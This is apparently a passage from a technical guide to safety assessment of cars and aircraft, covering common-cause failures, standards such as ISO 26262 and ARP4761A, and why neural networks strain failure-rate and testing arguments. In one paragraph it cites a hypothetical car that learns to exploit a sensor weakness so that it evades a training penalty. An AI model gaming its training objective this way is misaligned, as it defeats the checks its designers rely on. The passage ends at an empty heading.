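The first term covers faults that the test cannot find, which may persist for the life of the car. The second covers faults that arise after the relay passes the test, which persist for at most an hour. With Y at 90% and an invented rate of 10 FIT, the terms are 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 9 × 10⁻⁹, so the faults that the test misses make up more than 99.9% of the total. Testing more often would barely reduce the risk, while a test that found 95% of the faults would halve it.

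Drivers also find faults, for example when the steering feels heavier than usual. Designers of a driverless car cannot rely on anyone noticing such signs, so faults that a driver would have perceived become latent unless the car detects them itself.

### What a check must be able to find

All these calculations reset the exposure time to zero after each check. This is correct only if the check can distinguish a working element from a failed one and repair restores the failed one.

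Suppose the annual proof test of the single reactor valve shows that the valve moves but not that it closes tightly, so it misses 10% of the dangerous failures. These accumulate until someone replaces the valve, perhaps after 20 years (175,200 hours). The average probability of failure is then:

0.9 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 175,200 ÷ 2 = 1.3 × 10⁻²

This is almost three times the figure for a perfect test, and it moves the valve from the SIL 2 band to SIL 1. Testing every six months would lower it only to 1.1 × 10⁻², still in the SIL 1 band.

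Tests can also introduce failures. If technicians forget to reconnect the valve after one test in 500, the valve will be useless until the next test. This adds 2 × 10⁻³ to the average probability of failure, however often the valve is tested, and nearly doubles the figure that perfect tests every six months would give. The FAA tells manufacturers to account for reasonably anticipated maintenance errors.

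A part that passes its check may still be close to wearing out. The formulas use a constant failure rate, which the FAA accepts only for the period after early defects have appeared and before wear sets in. For parts that age within the life of the aircraft, manufacturers may have to set replacement times, because passing a check does not reverse wear.

Tests can miss systematic faults, and repairs can leave them in place. The robot controller that ignores its gate after a restart will pass any proof test that does not include a restart, and a replacement with the same program will have the same fault. Similarly, when a neural network misses a pedestrian, its hardware can still pass every self-test, and a fresh copy of the network will make the same error.

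## When redundant parts fail together

A second robot controller gives no protection against a faulty program if it runs the same program as the first, because both fail to respond to the gate at the same moment. Hardware channels can fail together too. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes how an Airbus A320 lost both of its elevator and aileron computers after the air conditioning failed. A batch of these computers contained a component that did not fully meet the required temperature range. Computers of a different type took over.

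When redundant parts fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. In *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems*, NASA's advice on spacecraft computers, Hodson, Loveless and colleagues (2024) warn that failure tolerance "relies critically" on assumptions about independence.

### The beta factor

The simplest model of common-cause failure divides each channel's failures into two groups. A share β strikes both channels at once, and the remaining share, 1 − β, strikes each channel independently. If each channel has failed with probability q, then:

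Probability that both have failed = ((1 − β) × q)² + β × q

For two channels that have each failed with probability 10⁻³, the results are:

| Share of common failures (β) | Independent failures of both | Common failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 9.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

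If two channels share only 5% of their failures, the pair is about 50 times as likely to fail as two fully independent channels. Adding a third channel that could also do the job alone would lower the probability of failure only from 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ if the shared failures struck all three. Keeping two channels but reducing the shared fraction, β, from 5% to 1% would lower it almost fivefold. Once a design has two channels, separating them better usually helps more than adding another.

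The reactor's two shut-off valves needed a proof test only every 4.4 years if they failed independently. If they share 5% of their dangerous undetected failures, the average probability of failure on demand is about βλT/2 + ((1 − β)λT)²/3. To keep this below 5 × 10⁻⁴, the operator has to test the valves every 1.9 years.

Few companies have enough failure data to measure β for their own equipment. IEC 61508 has a scoring method in which engineers award points for measures such as physical separation, different technologies and staff training. The score gives a β of 0.5% to 5% for controllers and 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. Engineering judgement can therefore change the calculated result for a redundant pair by a factor of ten. Hodson and colleagues note that the parameters are often rough approximations early in a project and can hide real differences between designs.

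In aviation, designers cannot use a small β (the fraction of failures that share a cause) to justify a known shared cause of a catastrophe. The FAA counts failures with a shared cause as one failure, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

### Looking for shared causes

ARP4761A uses three methods to find such causes. In a zonal safety analysis, engineers examine each compartment of the aircraft for equipment that could fail at the same time because it is close together. They might find the wires for the thrust reverser's control unit and second lock in one bundle, where chafing could short them together.

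A particular risk analysis starts from a threat, such as a fire, a bird strike or a burst tyre, and traces everything it could damage. Manufacturers usually respond with redundancy and physical separation. The Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, a report by experts from the aviation authorities of Brazil (ANAC), the EU (EASA), the United States (FAA) and Canada (TCCA), gives examples of where these measures fall short. An airframe may have too little room to separate two systems fully. Moving a pipe away from one threat may bring it within reach of another, and a fragment from one engine could hit the other engine wherever the designers run the pipes. In such cases the manufacturer must take all practical precautions and agree the remaining risk with the authority.

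A common mode analysis checks claims that parts fail independently. Each AND in a fault tree implies such a claim, for example about the control unit and the second lock. Engineers test each claim against a questionnaire adapted to the project, and record the effect of each possible shared cause and the protection against it. These causes include mistakes in specification, design, manufacturing, installation and maintenance. If one mechanic adjusts both locks using the wrong page of the manual, both may fail to hold even though their wiring and compartments are separate.

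The equivalent in ISO 26262 is dependent failure analysis. It also covers cascading failures, where one element's failure causes another to fail. Suppose the braking program and the program that monitors it run on one chip. A faulty clock could stop both, which is a common-cause failure. If the braking program overwrote the monitor's memory, that would be a cascading failure. In the standard, "freedom from interference" means the absence of cascading failures, while "independence" requires the absence of both kinds. Memory protection can therefore give the two programs freedom from interference without making them independent, because they still share the clock.

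### Lower rigour in return for independence

If two independent elements would both have to fail before anyone gets hurt, the standards allow less rigorous development of at least one of them.

Aircraft engineers identify groups of functions or items whose failures or design mistakes would together cause a failure condition. These groups resemble minimal cut sets but include mistakes as well as broken parts. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (Beland, 2008) presented the draft rules for assigning levels within such a group, which ARP4754A adopted in 2010. According to *ARP4754B Explained*, a guide from Jama Software, which makes requirements-management software, ARP4754B keeps the general principles, but the detailed method is now in ARP4761A.

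The automotive counterpart is ASIL decomposition, which divides a safety requirement between two elements. In the table, QM means ordinary quality management, and the aviation rows list the options in ARP4754A.

| Original level | Permitted allocations to independent elements |
|---|---|
| DAL A (catastrophic condition) | One at A and the others no lower than C, or two at B and the others no lower than C |
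| DAL B (hazardous condition) | One at B and the others no lower than D, or two at C and the others no lower than D |
| ASIL D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| ASIL C | B + A, or C + QM |
| ASIL B | A + A, or B + QM |

For the thrust reverser, the manufacturer could develop the second lock's circuit to level A and the more complicated control unit to level C, or both to level B. But if a mistake in the control unit could cause a hazardous condition without any failure of the lock, the unit would need level B under either option. A small, simple monitor is much easier to verify than a complex function. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes a typical use of the first option, with the monitor at level A and the complex function at level C.

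Independence has to cover both the requirements and the design. Two functions may have different requirements but run on the same type of processor, so a design mistake in the processor could affect both. The processor then needs the level required for the overall failure condition. Integration work on the elements also stays at the original level. Some certification specialists misunderstood the draft on this point, and Beland replied that two level B items do not easily make a level A function.

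He also joked about "DALgebra", in which A equals B plus B and B equals C plus C, so four level C items should be enough for a catastrophic condition. The aviation rules forbid this by requiring engineers to stay in the same row of the table however often they divide a function, so at least one function at level A or two at level B must remain.

ISO 26262 allows a requirement to be divided more than once. A company can divide an ASIL D requirement into C and A, then divide the C into B and A. It labels the three resulting elements B(D), A(D) and A(D), with the original level in parentheses. Each element must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself, so the braking computer and its checker must each be able to prevent unintended braking alone. Two copies of the same software generally do not qualify because they are not independent.

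Both standards base these allocations on the judgement that two separate, moderately rigorous developments will rarely contain mistakes that act together. Neither derives the allocations from measured numbers of design mistakes.

### Copies of the same program

Identical programs share every design mistake and, given the same inputs, fail together, so β for such mistakes is effectively 100%. The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, flight 501 on 4 June 1996, showed the consequences. Two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software, one active and one a backup, measured the rocket's position and motion.

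Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4. One routine, which served no purpose after lift-off, converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number had always stayed small enough, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity much faster. Less than 40 seconds after the main engine ignited, the conversion overflowed and the active unit shut itself down, as its designers had intended for such an error. The backup had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer used diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

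The inquiry board attributed the decision to shut down to a habit of considering only random hardware failures. A unit with a broken chip should stop and let a healthy backup take over. But when the fault was a software mistake, the same response shut down both units, even though the rest of their software still worked.

Ashmore and colleagues list similar cases. At NATS, Britain's air traffic control company, a backup flight server shut down because of the same software fault as the primary, and the outage affected up to 1,900 flights. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously on touchdown in Taipei. The crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and had to brake manually, stopping about 30 feet (9 metres) before the end of the runway. The software had completed more than 8.7 million flight cycles with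 no other report of this kind of failure, so a long service record had not ruled out a mistake shared by all three computers.

Giving the copies inputs from different sensors can help, because a strange value from one failed sensor may then reach only one copy. But healthy sensors on the same aircraft measure nearly the same conditions. On Ariane, both units correctly measured the same high velocity.

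### Programs by separate teams

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. If the programs failed independently, three mediocre ones could form a very reliable system.

The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same one million random cases and compared their answers with a reference program's.

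Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure probability was about 7 × 10⁻⁴. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. On two of those cases, eight programs failed. A majority vote among three programs failed 19 times less often, on average, than a single program. If failures had been independent, it would have failed more than 600 times less often.

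Some of the students had made the same mistake, but different mistakes could also cause failures on the same inputs because some cases were harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had described this effect mathematically in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. With E for the average over all inputs, two teams working separately both fail with probability:

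E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance, Var(θ), is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on these with probability 10% and never on the rest. One program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³, but two fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴. This is 100 times the 10⁻⁶ expected if failures were independent, even though the teams had no contact with each other. Learned models can also share errors when the same inputs are hard for them.

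Algirdas Avižienis, who had pioneered N-version programming, and his colleagues objected that the experiment had not followed the disciplined development that the method requires. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never claimed that multiple versions were useless. In their data, voting reduced failures considerably, but by far less than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would suggest. Ashmore and colleagues add that experiments of this kind have used students or hobby programmers, and that none has tested software from an aircraft-grade process.

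In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, two programs can fail together less often than if their failures were independent. In a 2006 study summarised by Ashmore and colleagues, Van der Meulen and Revilla examined more than 36,000 programs from a programming website. Using different languages made the programs more diverse. For example, programmers were more likely to write a faulty loop in C than in Pascal. But the benefit of using several versions shrank as the individual versions became more reliable, which limits how much aviation can gain from this approach.

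Aircraft makers use diversity cautiously. The A320's flight controls have two types of computer, each with a control channel and a monitoring channel, so they run four different programs. Airbus developed all four to the strictest software level of the time and treated the differences as an additional precaution. Boeing's 777 has three identical flight computers, each with three different processors, and most of the diversity comes from the processors and their compilers. On an earlier project, separate Boeing teams had asked so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. Separate teams also do not protect against a mistake in the requirements they all receive.

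### What aviation authorities expect

The regulations do not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, but the guidance was not explicit about a single development mistake that makes several channels fail. Authorities had disagreed over how much protection a manufacturer needed, especially in fly-by-wire flight controls, where computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Experts from the four authorities met from February 2022 to April 2025 to agree on a common approach for large aeroplanes.

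The Certification Management Team concluded that manufacturers need both "error minimization", which means rigorous development that leaves few mistakes, and "error tolerance", which means a design that limits the harm when a mistake takes effect. The architecture therefore still needs to provide protection even with Level A development. The assessment of error tolerance starts with designs that already meet the single-failure rule.

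For each catastrophic condition, the team expects manufacturers to look systematically for mistakes that could defeat the assumed independence. One way is to build an error fault tree, which is structured like an ordinary fault tree but contains mistakes in requirements, design and implementation, with no probabilities assigned to them. Engineers should first list every weakness, even those the design already protects against, and then evaluate that protection.

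The report names three main kinds of mitigation:

- **Monitors and alerts** detect wrong behaviour and trigger a response, such as switching to a backup. The same mistake must not affect both the monitor and the function it checks.
- **Functional independence** means providing a backup with different requirements, preferably a simpler one that uses fewer sensors.
- **Diversity** means using different architectures, designs or implementations, aimed at a specific weakness.

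Protection at a higher level of the system usually covers more mistakes. Two channels that run the same source code, built with different compilers, are protected against a compiler fault but not against a mistake in the code. A monitor that checks the aircraft's response could catch either if the effect crosses the monitor's threshold in time. The team recommends such monitors for flight control laws, the rules that turn pilot commands into movements of the control surfaces, because it is hard to write diverse specifications for these laws.

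A hypothetical example in the report is a flap controller whose command and monitoring channels contain identical input and output chips. A design mistake in the chip could corrupt the flap position that both channels send to the flight controls. To guard against this, the software calculates a check code before the data pass through the chip. If the chip changes the value, the flight control system detects the mismatch, rejects the data and uses a safe default. In this case, the check code is adequate protection without a second type of chip. It would not reveal a wrong position that the software itself had calculated.

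The team accepts that full error tolerance may be impractical in the most complex systems. The manufacturer must then reduce the remaining exposure to errors as far as practical and justify what is left. Service history, demonstrated simplicity, extra testing and crew action can support that justification, but none of them counts as error tolerance. Crew action adds little support, because manufacturers cannot easily validate a pilot's response to an error whose effects nobody has foreseen.

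The single-failure rule is stricter for broken parts than for design mistakes. A manufacturer cannot get a valve approved by arguing that a second one is impractical if the valve's failure alone would cause a crash, but it may be able to argue this way about a possible mistake in a shared requirement. The authorities agreed on the method and the evidence they expect, but thought they could not fully harmonise how much exposure is acceptable without overly prescriptive rules. They saw no need for new regulation, and manufacturers still have to agree on the acceptable exposure with their authority for each design.

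## Why a learned component does not fit the standards' idea of failure

A neural network is a mathematical formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To build a pedestrian detector for the braking function, engineers collect images from car cameras, and people mark every pedestrian in them. A training program runs the network on these images, measures how far its answers are from the marks, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the difference, repeating this many thousands of times. The engineers then freeze the weights and measure the error rate on images not used in training. In the car, the network receives each camera frame and returns a set of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a score between 0 and 1. The braking program acts on a box if its score is above a threshold.

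Engineers know in advance that a learned component will give some wrong answers. The National Academies report that deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, cut the error rate on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, from 26% to below 3%. Even at 3%, a network mislabels about one photograph in 33. The standards make no provision for a component that ships with a known error rate and has nothing to repair.

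### A specification that nobody can complete

ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can specify a component's behaviour in full and check each stage of development against the one before. Salay and colleagues (2017) argued that a component trained on examples breaks this assumption, because the examples replace the specification and can never cover every case.

Salay and colleagues cite evidence that rules can only partly define everyday categories such as "pedestrian", and that people also need examples. Defining a pedestrian as a person on foot, for instance, leaves hard cases such as a child on a scooter, a wheelchair user, a worker halfway out of a manhole and a cyclist who has just dismounted. If so, recognizing pedestrians may require machine learning, and more work would not produce the missing specification.

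*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) calls a subject "vague" if questions about it have no determinate answers. A network can still be accurate on a vague subject, but engineers can establish this only from experience and by comparing its answers with expert judgement. If two image labellers disagree about the dismounted cyclist, no document can settle whether the network failed.

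Engineers can specify parts of the task. For example, they can make the program discard any "pedestrian" taller than 9 feet (2.7 metres), because nobody is that tall. They can also set requirements for the training data, such as a minimum share of night-time images, and check the data against them. However, a network trained on data that meet every requirement may still miss people at night.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify a system against its specification. It traces the accidents to mistakes in the requirements, as with MCAS. Developers of a learned component face the same risk of wrong requirements, and they also lack the detailed specification that made verification effective in aviation.

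### Harm with nothing broken

Salay and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 counts a danger as a hazard only if it stems from a malfunction. On 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin recounts that the car had sensed her, but its classification of her kept changing and resetting in the five seconds before the collision. Uber was using its own braking system in place of Volvo's, and the car did not brake until a fraction of a second before impact. An analysis that looks for faults such as stuck valve drivers and drifting resistors would not find a classifier whose output keeps changing.

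The car industry addresses this problem in a separate standard, ISO 21448, which ISO published in 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, meaning hazards that arise because a function is not good enough for its task, even when everything works as designed. The standard calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency, and the circumstances that expose it a triggering condition. In the braking function, the insufficiency might be that the network rarely recognises people partly hidden by large objects, and the triggering condition might be a person pushing a bicycle across the road.

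ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | An adult crosses in daylight, and the car brakes in every test | A person in a carnival costume crosses, and the car would brake, but nobody has tried it |
| Hazardous | A low sun blinds the camera | The network misses a person pushing a bicycle, but nobody has tried it |

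The developers try to shrink both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. For known scenarios, they can improve the network, add a radar or restrict the conditions in which the function operates, and then test the result. To find unknown ones, they drive on public roads, run varied simulations and study accident reports. After the car goes on sale, they keep watching for scenarios they missed.

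The unknown hazardous scenarios are the hardest part because developers cannot list them, but developers can estimate how often new ones will appear. Suppose a test fleet drives one million kilometres and encounters 12 kinds of hazardous scenario exactly once each. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule, then gives a rate of about one new kind every 83,000 kilometres. This rate holds only for roads and weather like those in the test.

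Some uncertainty remains even in known scenarios. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes local instability, in which a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output, as a major failure mode of learned models. A car that brakes for a pedestrian in a grey coat may not brake for one in a patterned coat, so a successful test is weaker evidence about similar scenarios than it would be for a simple mechanical system. ISO 21448 also has no counterpart to the ASIL targets for random hardware failures, so each company has to choose and defend its own criterion for acceptable risk.

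ISO 26262 covers some unusual failures of learned systems. Salay and colleagues give the example of a car whose training penalises it for driving too close to others. The car might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors to avoid registering how close it is. The cause is a fault in the training objective, which engineers can analyse under the existing rules. Salay and colleagues also thought that learned components needed no new failure modes, because their faults, like most software faults, show up as an incorrect output for some input.

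### Weights that trace to no requirement

Under DO-178C, aviation's software standard, developers must link every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of that code and the test results. The links also work in reverse, so an assessor can check which requirement any line of code serves and find lines that serve none.

Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked at the autonomous-flight company Xwing, explain why this fails for a network. A model may have millions of weights, and different subsets become active for different inputs, so nobody can follow one weight's effect on the output. Engineers derive a flight controller's settings from physics or from a requirement, but a network's weights come from training data, so an assessor cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement. The network's inner layers also form representations that people cannot readily interpret.

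The DO-178C coverage tests are also much less useful for a neural network. The code that runs a network is mostly loops that multiply, add and compare the result with zero. A few images can execute every statement and both outcomes of every decision. This would satisfy the level B tests but leave almost everything the network has learned unexamined.

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021) reviews the current aerospace standards for software, hardware and systems, assesses whether they are compatible with typical machine-learning development, and outlines what a new standard would have to provide. SAE's committee and a EUROCAE group have since been jointly drafting that standard, ARP6983.

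Durand and colleagues propose tracing the data as well as the code. Developers would keep a version history of every image and label and record how they trained the model. A separate team would hold a certification data set that the developers never see. The developers would not try to explain the weights. Durand and colleagues compare this to how manufacturers qualify hardware, by testing its performance as a whole.

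Bloomfield and Rushby are much less confident in such black-box testing. They argue that assurance of critical systems rests largely on understanding how the implementation works in every circumstance, which is seldom feasible for learned behaviour, so random tests and robustness checks "deliver very low confidence". The comparison with hardware is weakest where small changes in input can change the result. A bolt that holds at 10 and 12 kilonewtons will almost certainly hold at 11, but a network that recognises two similar images may miss a third that lies between them. Formal verification tools can prove that a network's answer stays stable within a given range of inputs, but Durand and colleagues found them too slow for realistic aerospace models. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) instead defines four categories of evidence and a structured way to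 combine them in a safety argument.

### What became of the 2017 recommendations

Salay and colleagues also checked the 75 software techniques in the first edition of ISO 26262, of which 34 apply to individual units of code. About 40% of those 34 did not apply to a learned component. For instance, a rule against using one variable name for two purposes has no equivalent in a network. Some techniques needed adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers read code together. Others applied directly, such as fault injection, in which engineers break a network's connections or change its weights at random and observe the effect. But most of the highly recommended techniques that still applied were for the lower ASILs, which cover lower risks.

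Standards committees have since done some of what the paper recommended, mostly in new documents and not in ISO 26262 itself:

| Recommendation in 2017 | Later development |
|---|---|
| Broaden the definition of a hazard to include harm without a malfunction, such as a driver who trusts the automation too much | ISO 21448 covers such harm, including foreseeable misuse. The second edition of ISO 26262 still ties hazards to malfunctions. |
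| Require fault-detection methods designed for machine learning | ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, covers safety analysis of AI systems. |
| Accept partial specifications where a full one is impossible, and require specifications and coverage measures for training data | ISO/PAS 8800 sets requirements for data. ISO 26262 makes no such exception. |
| Do not encourage end-to-end learning, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering commands | The second edition of ISO 26262 contains no such rule. |
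| Describe techniques by their purpose, so that developers can use equivalents | The second edition still lists the rule on variable names. |

Companies have also developed their own methods. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from Torc, which develops self-driving lorries, cites the gaps that Salay and colleagues found and adapts failure modes and effects analysis to machine learning.

### Whether an error rate belongs in a fault tree

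IEC 61508 defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". A missed pedestrian fits this definition. Once its weights are fixed, the network will miss the pedestrian every time it receives the same image, until someone retrains it. Under the standards, the miss belongs in the same category as the wrong constant in the braking program, which has no failure rate. Yet developers routinely measure how often a network misses pedestrians, and the result closely resembles a failure rate.

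In August 2023 Ganesh Pai, a safety engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, asked the System Safety mailing list whether a machine-learning model has failure modes or a failure rate. He wrote in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* (Pai, 2023) that the committees drafting ARP6983 were discussing this, and that opinion was split, as it is for ordinary software. Draft guidance from EASA accepted both ideas for learned models, which Pai thought contradicted the agency's position that software has neither.

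DO-178C states that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, add that a program's past success can be a poor guide to its future. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fail on 29 February 2020. Another program might count its runs with a 16-bit counter, work correctly 65,535 times, and fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero.

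The opposing argument is that the inputs arrive by chance even though the program does not change. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a classic paper from 1993, agree that software is either correct or incorrect. But because its surroundings feed it an unpredictable series of inputs, its errors also occur at unpredictable times. The probability of failure is then:

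P(failure) = Σ P(x), summed over every input x that the program gets wrong

This probability depends on where the network operates as well as on its weights. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night. If one encounter in ten happens at night, it misses 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59% overall. If the manufacturer then sells the car in a place where half the encounters happen at night, the overall miss rate more than quadruples to 2.55%, even though the weights are the same.

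Daniels and Tudor's example of the counter has little bearing on a simple image classifier, which stores nothing between images. Their leap-year example is more relevant because the world can change after training. The measured error rate of a network trained before electric scooters became common may no longer apply.

### Pai's method in numbers

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a way to use such a rate. Its example is a system that warns pilots when their aircraft is taxiing toward a "No Entry" sign. A neural network checks each camera image for a sign, and a simple program confirms the sign if at least six of 12 successive results are positive.

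Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so a malfunction of the alert counts as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. In the fault tree, the network's contribution to such a malfunction may have a probability of up to 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign because there are two signs per flight on average. Under ARP4761A, such a calculation includes only hardware failures, so Pai leaves out mistakes in the ordinary software. But Pai does include insufficient performance by the network, and acknowledges that this departs from normal practice.

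The next step converts the target into a limit on missed images. The system fails to confirm a sign if the network misses it in seven or more of the 12 images. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, then:

P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The formula gives:

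| Share of images missed (p) | Probability of not confirming the sign |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |
| 12.4% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2% | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The target is met exactly at 12.4%, and Pai requires 10% to leave a margin. To check this, developers need enough test images to tell the two figures apart. Pai sets the tolerance ε at half the gap between them, 0.012, and accepts a probability δ of 10⁻³ that the measured rate is off by more than this. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of independent images:

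n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²) = 7.6 ÷ 0.000288, or about 26,400

An ordinary test programme can supply that many images. However, the method depends heavily on the assumption of independence. In the last row of the table, a network that misses one image in 50 would appear to reach 10⁻⁹ per sign, the figure used in aviation for catastrophic conditions.

Pai states that successive images are not independent, because the camera films the same scene. In the worst case, the network would either recognise a sign in all 12 images or miss it in all 12. With a miss rate of 10% per image, the system would then miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target rate, even though the network met its per-image requirement.

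Pai answers that the formula only sets the requirements, and that developers must verify them with realistic, correlated images. This is a fair defence if developers also test the top-level requirement directly. The per-image miss rate cannot replace that test. About 15,000 independent encounters with signs, all confirmed, would support the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. Pai also leaves false alarms to future work and says this makes the current requirements too optimistic.

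An error rate can therefore reasonably be included in a fault tree if it comes with a description of the conditions in which it holds. Combining it with the probabilities of other events is riskier. For example, multiplying a network's miss rate by the probability that the driver overlooks the pedestrian is valid only if the two failures are independent, and darkness can make both more likely.

### How far testing can go

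If neither a specification nor a careful process can show that a network is safe enough, developers might hope to show it through testing. For a system that fails at a constant rate λ, the probability of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, testers need a failure-free run long enough that a system failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−λt) to 0.05 gives t ≈ 3.0 ÷ λ.

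| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system running continuously | 1,000 systems running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years | 340 years |

An informative annex of IEC 61508 applies the same arithmetic to existing software. For continuous operation at SIL 4, it lists 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours at 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10⁹ at 99%. Daniels and Tudor list further conditions: the software, the hardware and the pattern of use must stay the same throughout, and testers must start again after a failure. A carmaker that updates its network every few months would have to restart the count of hours after each update.

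Butler and Finelli showed that the usual shortcuts do not help. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. With ten copies on test, the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average to appear. They also looked at models that predict reliability from how errors become rarer as programmers fix them. One such model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs from an experimental program, and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

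They found an exception for systems that receive few inputs but that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. A camera network handles many images a second, so the exception helps it little. Computers can process stored images faster than real time, but testers would still have to find new, independent scenes and label them correctly.

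The other classic paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), also concluded that nobody can confirm such extreme reliability for software. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) recalled that requirements such as a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour had prompted the original discussions. A failure-free record proves little. If testers start by treating all failure rates as equally plausible and then see t hours without a failure, a Bayesian calculation gives only a 50% probability of another t hours without one.

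Later researchers asked whether other evidence could close the gap. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) accept that expert judgement will remain necessary and examine how to base cautious claims on it. Suppose an expert is 99.9% confident that a program fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000. The cautious assumption is that, if the expert is wrong, the program always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand could then be as high as 0.001 + 0.00001, or about one in 1,000, with almost all of it due to the expert's doubt. On the same assumption, to support a claim of 10⁻⁹, the expert would need to have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, which nobody could credibly assert about a network whose workings they do not understand.

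Bishop took a different approach in a paper on whether safety needs ultra-reliable software. When software fails, something outside it often prevents an accident, and manufacturers correct faults that appear in service. Suppose one failure in 100 leads to an accident and the manufacturer removes each fault as soon as it causes its first failure. Ten hidden faults would cause at most 0.1 accidents on average over the fleet's life, regardless of its size.

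This argument requires someone to notice the first failure and correct its cause before the next. The crew of the Lion Air 737 MAX survived the MCAS fault on the flight before the accident, but the aircraft flew again with the fault still present. If a learned component misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, there may be no record of the error. Correction is also less certain. Salay and colleagues note that retraining on slightly different data can produce a network with a very different internal structure, so removing one error may introduce others and invalidate parts of the earlier safety assessment.

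Designers can also build the rest of the system so that it does not rely on the network being right. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building systems with machine learning, recommends this approach, treating a learned model as an unreliable component that may make mistakes "for unknown reasons at unknown times".

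## How errors of learned components repeat and persist

A system without single points of failure can tolerate many errors from a neural network. If a pedestrian detector misses someone in one camera frame, it can still detect them in the next, a fraction of a second later. If it misses them in every frame, a radar or a second network may still detect them. These safeguards fail when an error repeats from frame to frame, in every car that runs the same software, or in the second network meant to catch it.

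### Ten misses in a row

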